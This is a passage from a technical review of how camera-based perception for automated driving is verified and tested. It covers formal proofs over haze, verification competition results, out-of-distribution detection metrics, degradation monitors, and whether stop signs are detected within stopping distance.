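The network in this study was also much simpler than a road detector. It always returned exactly one box, so the proof did not have to cover non-maximum suppression, the step that discards duplicate boxes. *COMMIT* (2024) extends IoU bounds to three-dimensional boxes from systems that combine several sensors. It splits the range of a physical change into short intervals, bounds the IoU in each, and keeps the lowest bound.

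### Proofs over haze

DeepCert, the method behind the haze result in the BSI example, measures robustness along a physical parameter. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, give formulas for haze, contrast and blur, each with a strength $\epsilon$. For haze, every pixel $x$ moves towards the fog colour $C$:

$$x' = (1-\epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\,C$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the image is unchanged, and at $\epsilon = 1$ it is a single solid colour. DeepCert searches for the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the classifier gets an image wrong. It starts at 0.5, moves up if the classifier is right and down if it is wrong, and keeps halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.002. This search can miss failures when it relies on testing. If the classifier is right at 0.5 but wrong at 0.3, the search moves up and never tests 0.3.

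The formal version checks the whole interval from 0 to $\epsilon$ at every step. It gives a solver called Marabou the network's equations, the haze formula and the condition that some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If no value of $\epsilon$ in the interval satisfies all three, the classifier is provably correct throughout. Haze suits this method because a given photograph's pixel values change linearly with $\epsilon$. Paterson and colleagues tested contrast and blur but gave formal proofs only for haze.

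The proofs covered 30 images of one type of speed sign, at 32 by 32 pixels, and two small classifiers that correctly classified 82% and 85% of clean images. The table shows the smallest harmful change for three of the images.

| Image | Pixel change, model 1A | Pixel change, model 1B | Haze, model 1A | Haze, model 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
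| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |

On images 4 and 52, model 1B tolerates larger changes to individual pixels, but model 1A tolerates more haze. On image 114, the two models tolerate equally large pixel changes, but model 1A tolerates twice as much haze. A developer who chose a model by its certified radius could therefore pick the worse one for fog.

A high haze limit can also be meaningless. Paterson and colleagues' two most accurate models label a solid block of fog colour as one particular speed-limit sign, so they appear almost immune to haze on signs of that class.

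### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

The ISO/IEC 24029 series gives guidance on formal methods but does not specify how large the proved range must be. Part 1, from 2021, is a technical report, so it contains no binding requirements. It divides methods for assessing neural networks into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Part 2, from 2023, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods. It describes properties that a developer can try to prove, including stability (the output stays the same over a range of inputs), which suits class labels, and sensitivity (how far the output varies over that range), which suits the coordinates of a box.

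The developer must first define the domain. Wang and colleagues quote the 2022 draft of part 2, which defines a domain as a "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". By that definition, haze up to a stated density is a more natural domain than a certified radius, which does not correspond to any attribute of the environment.

### The largest networks and images so far

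The best public record of what formal proofs can handle comes from an annual contest in which verification tools try to prove or refute the same properties within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The table shows the winner's results, for α,β-CROWN, on four sets of image tasks.

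| Network | Image size | Range | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 classifier, 138 million parameters | 224 × 224 | small changes to between one pixel and all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO detector | 52 × 52 | small changes to the image | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 1 to 15 grey levels on every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 32 × 56 | tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |

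VGG-16 is large, but some of its tasks change only one pixel. The detector's images have about 8,000 values, while a full high-definition frame has over six million. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) also used images with about 8,000 values. The detector passes if at least one sufficiently confident box still predicts the object, even if there are false detections elsewhere. The largest input in the 2026 contest had 1.2 million values, and the tools refuted all six of its properties. Refuting a property is easier than proving one because a single counterexample is enough.

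The traffic sign result is the most discouraging for driving. These classifiers were designed for devices with little computing power, and the best of them correctly classifies 96% of German signs. Yet no tool proved that any of them withstands a change of even one grey level.

Networks trained specifically to make their robustness provable reach higher certified accuracy, but they are less accurate on clean images. The best certified accuracy that Ladner and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 is 66.0% if every pixel may change by up to two grey levels, with 83.5% accuracy on clean images. At eight grey levels, a common limit in attack tests, the best certified accuracy falls to 35.5% and clean accuracy to 57.2%.

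A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produced it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, proved all 200 properties of two small vision transformers, while the winner proved 123. The winner's team had designed that set of properties and left out nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so the set was very unlikely to expose a false proof. Ladner and colleagues list a long-term goal of producing proofs that other software can check.

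### Are the provable ranges large enough to matter?

The main objection to all these results is that the ranges they cover are too small or too artificial. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C changes each pixel value by about 20 grey levels, more than 100 times the 0.15 in the smoothing example. A certificate for such a small range gives no guarantee against rain or a dirty lens. It does cover the worst possible change within its range, which no random test can do, but an attacker on the road has little reason to stay within that range.

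Much of this objection does not apply to proofs over a physical parameter. For image 114, the proof for model 1A covers haze up to about 0.45. If the fog is white, that much haze brightens a black pixel by 115 grey levels, whereas the same model provably tolerates changes of only about half a grey level when every pixel can change independently. If the sign is 20 metres away, this much haze corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres, which a developer can compare with the operational design domain.

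A range defined in physical units can still be small. The indoor classifiers in the table were tested on camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. The benchmark also converts each movement into a separate range for every pixel. This discards the link between pixels, which is what makes physical parameters easier to handle.

The proof is also only as realistic as its formula. DeepCert's formula makes haze equally thick at every distance, and scores in simulated fog poorly predict scores in real fog. Each proof covers every haze level up to a limit, but only for a single photograph, so signs must still be sampled. Claiming that 95% of signs are safe up to a given haze level requires a successful proof for each of at least 59 independent signs.

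When only one parameter varies, careful testing is nearly as good as proof. In DeepCert, testing and proof gave the same haze limit on all 30 images, and 500 evenly spaced tests would cover the whole scale in steps of 0.002. Proof becomes much more valuable when several conditions vary together. Testing every combination of six conditions at that spacing would take about 16 quadrillion runs per image.

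Early results suggest that proofs over a few parameters are feasible. One set of tasks in the 2026 contest uses a network that generates small pictures of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the vehicle's distance and four for the surroundings. The winning tool settled 20 of the 21 tasks, proving 8 and refuting 12. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so a developer would still need evidence that those pictures resemble what a camera records on the road.

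## How are detectors scored on objects they were never trained to recognise?

Researchers score how well a detector tells known objects from unknown ones and, separately, how many of the unknown objects it finds. A detector can do well on one score and very badly on the other. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues found in *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) that one road detector scored 96.6% at separating known from unknown objects but detected only 4.2% of the unknown ones.

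A detector that sees a sofa on a motorway should output a warning, or a box labelled "unknown" that the planner can steer around. But *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary training treats every unlabelled object as background, so the detector learns not to report it. When a detector does report an unknown object, it assigns it a known class, often with high confidence. In an example from *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026), a detector labels a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96.

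### Telling known objects from unknown ones

Most methods keep the detector and add a score to each of its boxes for how unfamiliar the contents look. The usual measure of such a score $s$ is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unknown object scores higher than a randomly chosen known one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\left(s_{\text{unknown}} > s_{\text{known}}\right)$$

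The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well a detector's scores separate unknown objects from known ones across all thresholds. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. In use, a vehicle needs a single threshold above which it raises a warning. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of known objects that trigger a warning when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

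Many papers define FPR95 differently. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) follows the convention in this field and treats known objects as the positives. Its FPR95 is the share of unknown objects accepted as known when the threshold accepts 95% of known objects. This is the rate of missed unknowns when 5% of known objects are wrongly flagged as unknown. Lower is better under both definitions, but the numbers are not comparable.

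Lee and colleagues use the same convention. The table shows their results for a detector trained on the road dataset BDD100K and tested on unknown objects from COCO.

| Method | Basis of the score | AUROC | Unknown boxes accepted as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | The detector's own confidence | 75.9% | 80.8% |
| VOS | The detector's class scores, after retraining with artificial outliers | 86.5% | 45.9% |
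| SAFE | A small extra network that reads the detector's internal features | 92.0% | 23.9% |
| PLUM | Distance between the box's features and those of known classes | 95.1% | 24.4% |

PLUM is Lee and colleagues' own method, and much of its advantage comes from using several thresholds. A single threshold on the same features, set to flag 5% of known boxes, flagged from 0% to 36.6% of them on BDD100K, depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the edge of the image. A car just entering the camera's view would therefore cause far more false warnings than one in the middle. PLUM compares each box only with known boxes of similar size and position, which narrows the range to 2.6% to 5.8%.

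Some of the separation may come from differences between the datasets rather than between the objects. Lee and colleagues also scored patches of background, where a method that responds only to objects should get an AUROC of 50%. PLUM stayed within 6 points of 50% in three of four pairs of datasets but reached 73.5% in the other, so there it was partly detecting which dataset a photograph came from.

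Görnhardt and colleagues check the detector's label with SAM3, a large general-purpose vision model. If the detector reports a cow, they prompt SAM3 to find cows in the same image and treat the object as unknown if SAM3 finds none there. The method worked best when the detector's box and SAM3's box needed to overlap only slightly (an IoU of 0.1). They warn that this result may not carry over to other settings, because known and unknown objects never share an image in the standard test. On a road, a real cow next to an unknown animal could cause the method to accept the unknown animal as a cow.

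### A thousand false warnings for each true one

Unknown objects are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose one object in 10,000 is unknown, and a monitor catches 95% of unknown objects with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The number of false warnings for each true one is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 9{,}999}{0.95 \times 1} \approx 1{,}050$$

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common unknown objects are, so they do not show how many false warnings a detector would raise for each true one. Lee and colleagues' test on BDD100K has 206,339 known boxes and 2,382 unknown ones, a ratio of about 87 to one. Görnhardt and colleagues use a few hundred images from each dataset to make the two groups similar in size. If PLUM flagged 5% of known objects and 76% of unknown ones, as in the test, it would raise about 660 false warnings for each true one on a road where one object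 in 10,000 is unknown.

For true warnings to be as common as false ones, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence requires testing about 30,000 independent known objects without a false alarm. Waiting for several warnings in a row may not help much, because false alarms, like missed signs, are likely to cluster in successive frames.

The harm from false warnings depends on how the vehicle responds to them. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists responses that include emergency braking, handing control to a driver, switching to a backup sensor and storing the image for later training. False warnings that only store an image do little harm, but a thousand needless emergency stops would be more dangerous than an unrecognised object on the road.

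### Objects that never get a box

AUROC covers only objects for which the detector returned a box. Open-set measures start from the labelled unknown objects in the test images instead. The detector can box such an object and call it unknown, box it and give it a known class, or ignore it. Montoya and colleagues count an object as ignored if no box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with it. Unknown recall is the share of unknown objects that the detector finds and calls unknown:

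$$R_U = \frac{\text{unknown objects labelled "unknown"}}{\text{all unknown objects}}$$

Absolute open-set error (AOSE) is the number of unknown objects that the detector assigns to a known class. It grows with the size of the test set, so Montoya and colleagues divide it by the number of unknown objects and call the result normalised open-set error (nOSE). If a detector labels 10 of 100 unknown objects as unknown, labels 20 as cars or pedestrians and misses the other 70, its unknown recall is 10%, its AOSE is 20 and its nOSE is 20%.

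Wilderness impact (WI) measures how much these mistakes dilute the detections of known classes:

$$\text{WI} = \frac{P_{\text{known}}}{P_{\text{known+unknown}}} - 1$$

Wilderness impact is a detector's precision on known classes without unknown objects in the test, divided by its precision with them, minus one. Suppose a detector returns 1,000 detections of known classes, 900 of them correct, and adding unknown objects produces 50 more detections, all wrong. Precision falls from 0.900 to 0.857, and the wilderness impact is 0.05. The score depends on how many unknown objects the tester adds, so results from different test sets are not comparable.

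A detector that ignores every unknown object scores zero, the best possible result, on AOSE, nOSE and wilderness impact, so each of these metrics should be reported alongside unknown recall.

### What was wrong with the standard test

Since 2022, most researchers have used a test set that came with VOS. It takes known objects from BDD100K or PASCAL VOC and unknown ones from the general photo collections COCO or Open Images. The test treats every detection in the "unknown" images as a mistake, even if the detector has correctly found a known object such as a person. This is valid only if those images contain no known objects, but Montoya and colleagues found people or parts of people in 106 of them and dining tables, a PASCAL VOC class, in 142.

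The test also excludes images without detections. One detector trained on BDD100K detected nothing in 59% of the Open Images photographs, so its published scores were based on the other 41%. In the remaining images, the test does not check what a box contains. If a detector misses a group of camels but reports a car in the sand behind them, it gets full credit when the monitor flags the car.

Montoya and colleagues removed the faulty images, added new ones for the PASCAL VOC tests and checked them by hand. The corrected set has 7,767 images. Removing the faulty images hardly changed AUROC. With unknown objects from COCO, VOS has an AUROC of 86.5% on the original BDD100K test in Lee and colleagues' comparison and 84.8% on the corrected one. Using the open-set measures changed the results much more. The table shows detectors trained on BDD100K and tested on the corrected COCO images. The last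 column is 100% minus the two columns before it.

| Detector and monitor | AUROC | Labelled unknown | Given a known class | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, LaRD | 96.6% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 95.1% |
| Faster R-CNN retrained with VOS | 84.8% | 4.7% | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| RT-DETR, MSP | 79.4% | 11.8% | 15.4% | 72.8% |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis distance | 99.1% | 25.0% | 0.2% | 74.8% |

VOS scores 12 AUROC points below LaRD, yet it finds slightly more unknown objects. The choice of detector matters more here than the choice of monitor, because a monitor can't flag an object unless the detector has drawn a box around it. With RT-DETR, a good monitor turns most of the wrong labels into warnings but doesn't help with the 75% of objects that the detector misses.

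Montoya and colleagues also sorted unknown objects by their similarity to the known classes. A zebra is "near" for a detector trained to recognise horses. For classifiers, *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes a similar split into near and far test sets, and near objects are usually harder. Detectors, however, correctly flagged about 14% of near objects as unknown on average, compared with 3 to 9% of the most distant ones, though they also mislabelled near objects as a known class more often. AUROC did not differ clearly between near and far objects.

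These recall figures probably overstate the danger on roads, because the detector was trained on street scenes and tested on objects such as pizzas and giraffes, which a car has little need to detect. Recall also depends on the confidence threshold, which Montoya and colleagues set for the best performance on known classes. A lower threshold would produce more boxes for the monitor to evaluate.

### Unknown objects in street scenes

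Some benchmarks test models on unusual objects in road scenes. CODA, which Kaican Li and colleagues published in 2022, has 1,500 driving scenes with about four unusual objects in each. Standard road detectors reached an average recall of at most 12.8% on it. SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021, tests whether a model can mark every pixel that belongs to an unusual object. Pixel scores are more forgiving than detection scores because a segmentation model gives every pixel a value, while a detector can return no box for an object.

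OoDIS, a newer benchmark, scores how well models detect each unusual object separately. It includes Fishyscapes and two datasets from SegmentMeIfYouCan, RoadObstacle and RoadAnomaly. The table gives the average precision that Ilyas and colleagues report over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS, which groups uncertain pixels into objects | 8.1 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
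| ZS-OVOD, which searches for objects named in a text prompt | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| SynOE-OD, best version for each test | 57.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

For their SynOE-OD method, Ilyas and colleagues asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, used an image generator to insert them into road photographs, and checked the results with a detector that accepts text prompts. They then fine-tuned ordinary detectors with one additional class for unknown objects. The fine-tuning lowered mAP on known classes only slightly, from 42.2 to 40.6.

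They also counted hits and false boxes for VOS and one version of the method, both trained on the same road images. LostAndFound is an older dataset of small obstacles on roads.

| Test | Unknown objects | Found by VOS | Found by SynOE-OD | False boxes from SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 2.9% | 85% | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 39.8% | 57% | 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 17.3% | 65% | 2,565 |

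Finding 85% of obstacles is a large improvement on 3%, but SynOE-OD still returns one to three false boxes for each object it finds. The test images were chosen because they contain unusual objects. Such objects are rare on ordinary roads, so almost all of the boxes there would be false.

These objects are also probably not all unknown to the detector. Ilyas and colleagues started from detectors pretrained on large general collections such as COCO, which includes labelled sheep, cows and dogs, and their painted objects include animals. RoadAnomaly contains flocks of sheep. The results show that a detector can learn to put a wide variety of objects into one "unknown" class, which is useful for a vehicle, but they are weaker evidence that it can detect an object unlike anything in its training.

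### Should a monitor flag novelty or mistakes?

Ferreira and colleagues argue that testers should grade a monitor on whether it catches the model's mistakes, rather than on whether it flags unfamiliar inputs. A detector may handle its first snowfall well but make mistakes on familiar scenes. Testers can use the same images for both kinds of grading and change only which ones the monitor should flag.

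A monitor can score considerably lower when it is judged on detecting mistakes instead of novelty. Suppose a classifier trained without snowy images receives 900 images in ordinary weather and 100 in snow. It mislabels 45 of the ordinary images and 40 of the snowy ones. A monitor that flags only the 100 snowy images has an AUROC of 100% for detecting novelty. For detecting mistakes, its AUROC is about 70%, because it flags 40 of the 85 mistakes and 60 of the 915 correct answers.

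Ferreira and colleagues report that monitors based on the model's confidence do well at detecting novelty and attacks but seem to do worse at detecting the model's errors. When a classifier is given an object of unknown class, detecting novelty is the same as detecting an error, because every answer the classifier can give is wrong.

Grading a monitor on whether it flags the model's mistakes is a better test of whether it prevents harm than grading it on whether it flags novel inputs. However, the result applies only to one version of one model, so a retrained model needs a new test. For a detector, someone must also decide what counts as a mistake, for example whether one missed pedestrian or a box with an IoU of 0.49 does. Detecting novelty also matters in its own right if a vehicle has to recognise that it has left its operational design domain.

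### Images too degraded to trust

Some monitors judge the whole image. In thick fog a detector may return no boxes at all, and its output then looks the same as for an empty road. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, add a small branch to a detector that reads its internal features and ignores its detections. They train the branch to give similar codes to images with the same kind of damage, whatever the images show. The average code of clean images then serves as a reference $\mu$, and an image with code $z$ gets the score

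$$S = 1 - z \cdot \mu$$

Both codes have length 1, so the score is 0 if they match and rises as they diverge. The branch adds 0.67 milliseconds to the 4.87 milliseconds that the YOLOv10-m detector takes per image.

The test used COCO images with a mixture of standard corruptions. Here the degraded images are the positives, so the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that the monitor rejects.

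| Severity level | AUROC | AUROC of detector confidence | False alarms at 95% detection | Degraded images missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6% | 52.9% | 57.1% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 89.7% | 56.9% | 35.2% | 19.7% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 61.5% | 39.0% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 69.7% | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 77.7% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

The confidence scores come from another detector, RetinaNet, and at level 1 they are barely better than guessing. The last two columns describe the same monitor on the same images but use different definitions of FPR95. At level 1, the result is 57% in one column and 26% in the other, so confusing the two definitions could more than double a result or halve it.

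The monitor does worse in real weather. On the Seeing Through Fog dataset, its AUROC was 77.4% for dense fog and 68.9% for heavy snow. Training with simulated weather raised these to 81.5% and 71.9%. The monitor also does poorly on some simulated corruptions. Its AUROC is 55% for light spatter on the lens, although it separates even the lightest JPEG compression from clean images almost perfectly.

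Ferreira and colleagues argue that these scores measure the wrong thing, because they show whether the monitor detects damage, and damage does not always cause mistakes. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not predict failure on a given image. They compared AUROC with the detector's loss of mAP over 120 combinations of damage and severity. The rank correlation was 0.85, so the types of damage that the monitor detects most easily also tend to reduce mAP most. The ordinary correlation was only 0.41, so the score predicts the size of the loss poorly.

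### The price of refusing

A monitor that rejects inputs makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves the vehicle with fewer of them. Two numbers describe this trade-off at each threshold:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{inputs accepted}}{\text{all inputs}} \qquad\qquad \text{selective accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct answers on accepted inputs}}{\text{inputs accepted}}$$

In the snow example, the classifier is right on 915 of 1,000 images. The table compares ways of rejecting 100 of them.

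| Which images the monitor rejects | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.5% |
| 100 at random (on average) | 90% | 91.5% |
| The 100 snowy images | 90% | 95.0% |
| All 85 mistakes and 15 correct answers | 90% | 100% |

A developer can plot selective accuracy against coverage for every threshold and read off the coverage that remains at the required accuracy. This curve is more useful than AUROC for choosing a monitor because it reflects the model's own accuracy and the actual mix of inputs. For a detector, mAP on the accepted images can replace selective accuracy.

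The share of rejected images should appear beside the score, as with Hawkins's traffic-sign system. Becker and colleagues' monitor, for example, would have to reject 57% of clean images to catch 95% of the lightly degraded ones.

Coverage also does not show when rejections happen. With 99% coverage over an hour of driving, the rejected frames could be scattered singly through the hour, leaving gaps that tracking software can bridge, or they could fall in one 36-second run inside a fog bank, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 480 metres. Ferreira and colleagues note that the usual fallbacks are risky in the second case, because a driver may need too long to take over and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway. A road test should therefore also report the longest unbroken run of rejected frames.

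## Does the system recognise an object in time to stop?

A perception system recognises an object in time if the object is still beyond the vehicle's stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues' NIST study, published in January 2026, bases a robustness criterion on this comparison. In clear weather with an open view, their five detectors recognised a stop sign well before a car at 30 miles per hour would have had to react. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, they recognised it only from 11 to 14 metres away, but the car would have needed about 26 metres to stop.

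*A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) had already made this comparison, reporting that lidars in dense fog did not detect objects far enough away for an emergency stop. Vassilev and colleagues use the comparison as a pass/fail test on about 2,000 simulated scenes. Several of their choices change which systems pass, sometimes in opposite directions.

### Where the 26 metres come from

A car travelling at speed $v$ covers a distance of $vt$ during the reaction time $t$, before the brakes act. Friction then slows it with a force of at most $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient of the road, $m$ the car's mass and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. Setting the car's kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, equal to this force times the braking distance gives $v^2/(2\mu g)$, and the mass cancels out. The stopping distance is therefore

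$$s = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

Vassilev and colleagues calculate stopping distances using friction coefficients of 0.75 for dry asphalt and 0.25 for wet. At 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second), the car stops in 25.84 metres on a dry road and 50.72 metres on a wet one. These distances fit a reaction time of about one second, in which the car travels 13.4 metres. Braking then takes another 12 metres on the dry road and 37 on the wet one. The tests use 25.55 metres for the dry road, but the difference is too small to matter.

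Vassilev and colleagues give 0.82 to 0.93 seconds as the reaction time of an autonomous vehicle, but these figures come from human drivers. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed how quickly test drivers in California took control after their car had alerted them to a failure. The average was 0.82 seconds in ten cases of bad weather and 0.93 seconds in eleven cases involving other road users. Neither figure includes the time a person needs to notice a hazard or measures how fast software can apply the brakes. If software needed only 0.3 seconds, the dry stopping distance would fall to about 16 metres. A manufacturer should use the delay it has measured between the camera image and the brakes.

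The friction values are also debatable. According to *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, most cars can brake at 0.7 g or more in an emergency, and at 0.4 g or more on a wet road even with bald tyres. A value of 0.75 therefore means an emergency stop, although Vassilev and colleagues describe the result as comfortable. Their wet value of 0.25 is close to the guide's figure for snow, 0.22. Using 0.4 instead would give a wet stopping distance of about 36 metres.

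Road designers make far more cautious assumptions, with braking at 0.35 g and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds. For 30 miles per hour, the Texas transport department's *Sight Distance* gives 110.3 feet for the reaction and 86.4 feet for braking, and rounds the total up to 200 feet, or 61 metres. That is 35 metres more than NIST's figure for a dry road, and the longer reaction time accounts for about 20 metres of the difference.

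### A mean confidence with a deadline

Five detectors examine each image: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two sizes of DETR, and RT-DETR. The score $\bar{p}$ is their mean confidence in the stop sign, with any confidence below 0.20 counted as zero. Vassilev and colleagues define a safety region in which the car is at least its stopping distance $s$ from the sign and the mean is high enough:

$$d \ge s \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{p}(d) \ge 0.75$$

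The system passes only if the mean enters this region and then stays at 0.75 or above for the rest of the approach, because a planner that has begun to brake might release the brakes if the sign seems to disappear.

Vassilev and colleagues also use the standard deviation of the five confidences as an approximate measure of robustness. A wide spread means that the models disagree. But the spread is zero when all five miss the sign, and about 0.4 when four are 90% confident and the fifth detects nothing, so total failure scores better than detection by four of the five models. Vassilev and colleagues recognise this problem and treat a narrow spread around a low mean as a sign that the whole system has failed. They still used the spread to choose which weather settings to examine more closely in their second set of tests, so they could have missed conditions in which every model fails.

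### 2,028 approaches to a stop sign

The simulated tests, all at a constant 30 miles per hour, ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

| Condition | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud, rain and fog, each | 0, 33.33 and 66.67% | 0 to 100% |
| Direction of the sun | 0°, 120° and 240° | 0 to 360° |
| Height of the sun | −10°, 23.33° and 56.67° | −90° to 90° |
| Obstacles and changes to the sign | none; an ambulance hiding a little of the sign; an ambulance hiding more; a fire engine behind the sign | adds a tree, a pole, a pedestrian, two bushes, graffiti, two versions of an adversarial patch and a low-resolution sign |

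The first set covers every combination of five conditions, with three settings each, and four kinds of obstruction, for a total of $3^5 \times 4 = 972$ scenarios. The second set has 1,056 scenarios and uses finer steps for the conditions that mattered most. Vassilev and colleagues call the rapid growth in combinations a fundamental limit of their design, and suggest random sampling or a search guided by the worst results.

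CARLA's weather percentages, like the severity levels of corruption benchmarks, have no physical units. The documentation of Scenic, a language for writing test scenarios, describes them as plain scales from 0 to 100. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) addresses this problem for artificial rain in closed test facilities. It compares the raindrops with those in natural rain, calculates an equivalent rainfall with an uncertainty band, and checks that the sensors respond as they do in real rain. A similar conversion for CARLA would make the tested range usable.

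Every scenario contains a stop sign, so the tests don't measure false alarms. A detector that reported a stop sign with full confidence in every image would pass all 2,028 tests. Running the same scenes with the sign removed would reveal false alarms with little extra work.

### What delayed recognition

Vassilev and colleagues write that a significant portion of the scenarios showed robust performance, but they do not give a pass rate, so a later study cannot compare another system with theirs. Fog and a low sun had the largest effects of the weather conditions. More fog lowered YOLOv8's confidence at every level of obstruction. They describe eight failures in detail:

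| Scenario | Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Mean finally reaches 0.75 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | clear day, ambulance | about 0 | 13.6 m |
| 325 | night, 67% rain, ambulance | about 0 | 12.6 m |
| 330 | day, 67% rain, 33% cloud, ambulance | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| 689 | night, 67% cloud, 33% rain, 33% fog, ambulance | about 0 | 11 to 12 m |
| 156 | low sun, 100% cloud and rain, 57% fog, tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
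| 438 | clear, high sun, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| 690 | clear, sun at −10°, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| 842 | low sun, 71% fog, altered sign | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

In the first four scenarios, the same ambulance obstructs the sign. In clear daylight, the ambulance delayed recognition until the car was 13.6 metres from the sign. Rain, darkness and fog delayed recognition by another 1 to 2.6 metres, or less than 0.2 seconds of driving. Vassilev and colleagues present the last two of these cases as combined effects of weather and obstruction, but the ambulance accounts for nearly all of the delay. The ambulance may have hidden too much of the sign for anyone to recognise it from farther away. Showing the same frames to people, as in the experiments on the human-tolerated range, would settle that.

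Scenarios 438 and 690 show why the mean has to stay above the threshold. In 690 it reached 0.82 at 19.55 metres, fell to 0.40 three metres later, and did not recover until about 8 metres. Most of the distances Vassilev and colleagues quote for these scenarios are three metres apart. At this speed, a camera taking 30 images a second would record six or seven frames every three metres, so shorter drops may have been missed.

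Their explanation for 690, intense glare from a sun directly ahead, is doubtful because a height of −10° puts the sun below the horizon, and they treat the same setting as night elsewhere. The altered sign also reached the threshold slightly earlier in dense fog than in bright sunshine, which suggests that a difference of a few metres between two single scenarios means little.

### Two drives on a real road

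Vassilev and colleagues also recorded camera images from a test car with a human driver. In both drives, a person standing in front of the stop sign partly hid it.

At 10 miles per hour, mean confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres and stayed high until about 12. It dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres, then passed 0.75 again at about 7 metres. Vassilev and colleagues call this unsafe because confidence collapsed inside the safety region. But the car needed only 5.84 metres to stop, so it could still have stopped after confidence recovered. The gap would probably not have affected a vehicle that keeps detected signs in memory, as three of the four production cars in Wang and colleagues' tests did. The test for a lasting detection should therefore use the perception system's output after tracking, at least for stationary objects, because a remembered position is much less useful for a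 pedestrian.

At 25 miles per hour, all five models missed the sign from 39 metres down to the stopping distance of just under 20 metres, so the mean stayed close to zero with almost no spread. The mean passed 0.75 when the car was just over 13 metres from the sign. This is a clear failure by the study's rule, but that verdict depends on the borrowed reaction time. Braking from 25 miles per hour takes 8.5 metres on dry asphalt, so a car that reacted within 0.4 seconds could have made an emergency stop from 13 metres.

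The models recognised the sign at 28 metres in one drive and 13 metres in the other, although a sign looks much the same from a given distance at either speed. Motion blur may have contributed to the difference, or the person may have stood in a slightly different place. One drive at each speed can provide only qualitative support for the simulation, which is how Vassilev and colleagues present the drives.

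### Five detectors and one car

Averaging the confidence of five models can give the wrong result for a car that uses only one of them. If three models are 99% confident and two miss the sign, the mean is 0.59 and the system fails, though a car using any of the three would have recognised the sign. If four models are 95% confident and one misses the sign, the mean is 0.76 and the system passes, but a car using the model that missed it would drive past the sign.

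Counting confidences below 0.20 as zero makes the test slightly stricter. If two of the five models miss the object, the mean cannot exceed 0.60, so the test requires at least four to detect it. If one model misses it, the other four must average almost 0.94. This is a demanding voting rule, and nothing suggests that a manufacturer would use it. A confidence of 0.75 also may not mean the same thing in YOLOv8 as in DETR, because each model calculates confidence differently.

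Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how far several models can correct one another. They ran up to five detectors on 2,000 CARLA images and calculated two shares, averaged over the images:

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \text{share of objects that all models get wrong}$$

$$\text{certainty} = 1 - \text{share of objects that at least one model gets wrong}$$

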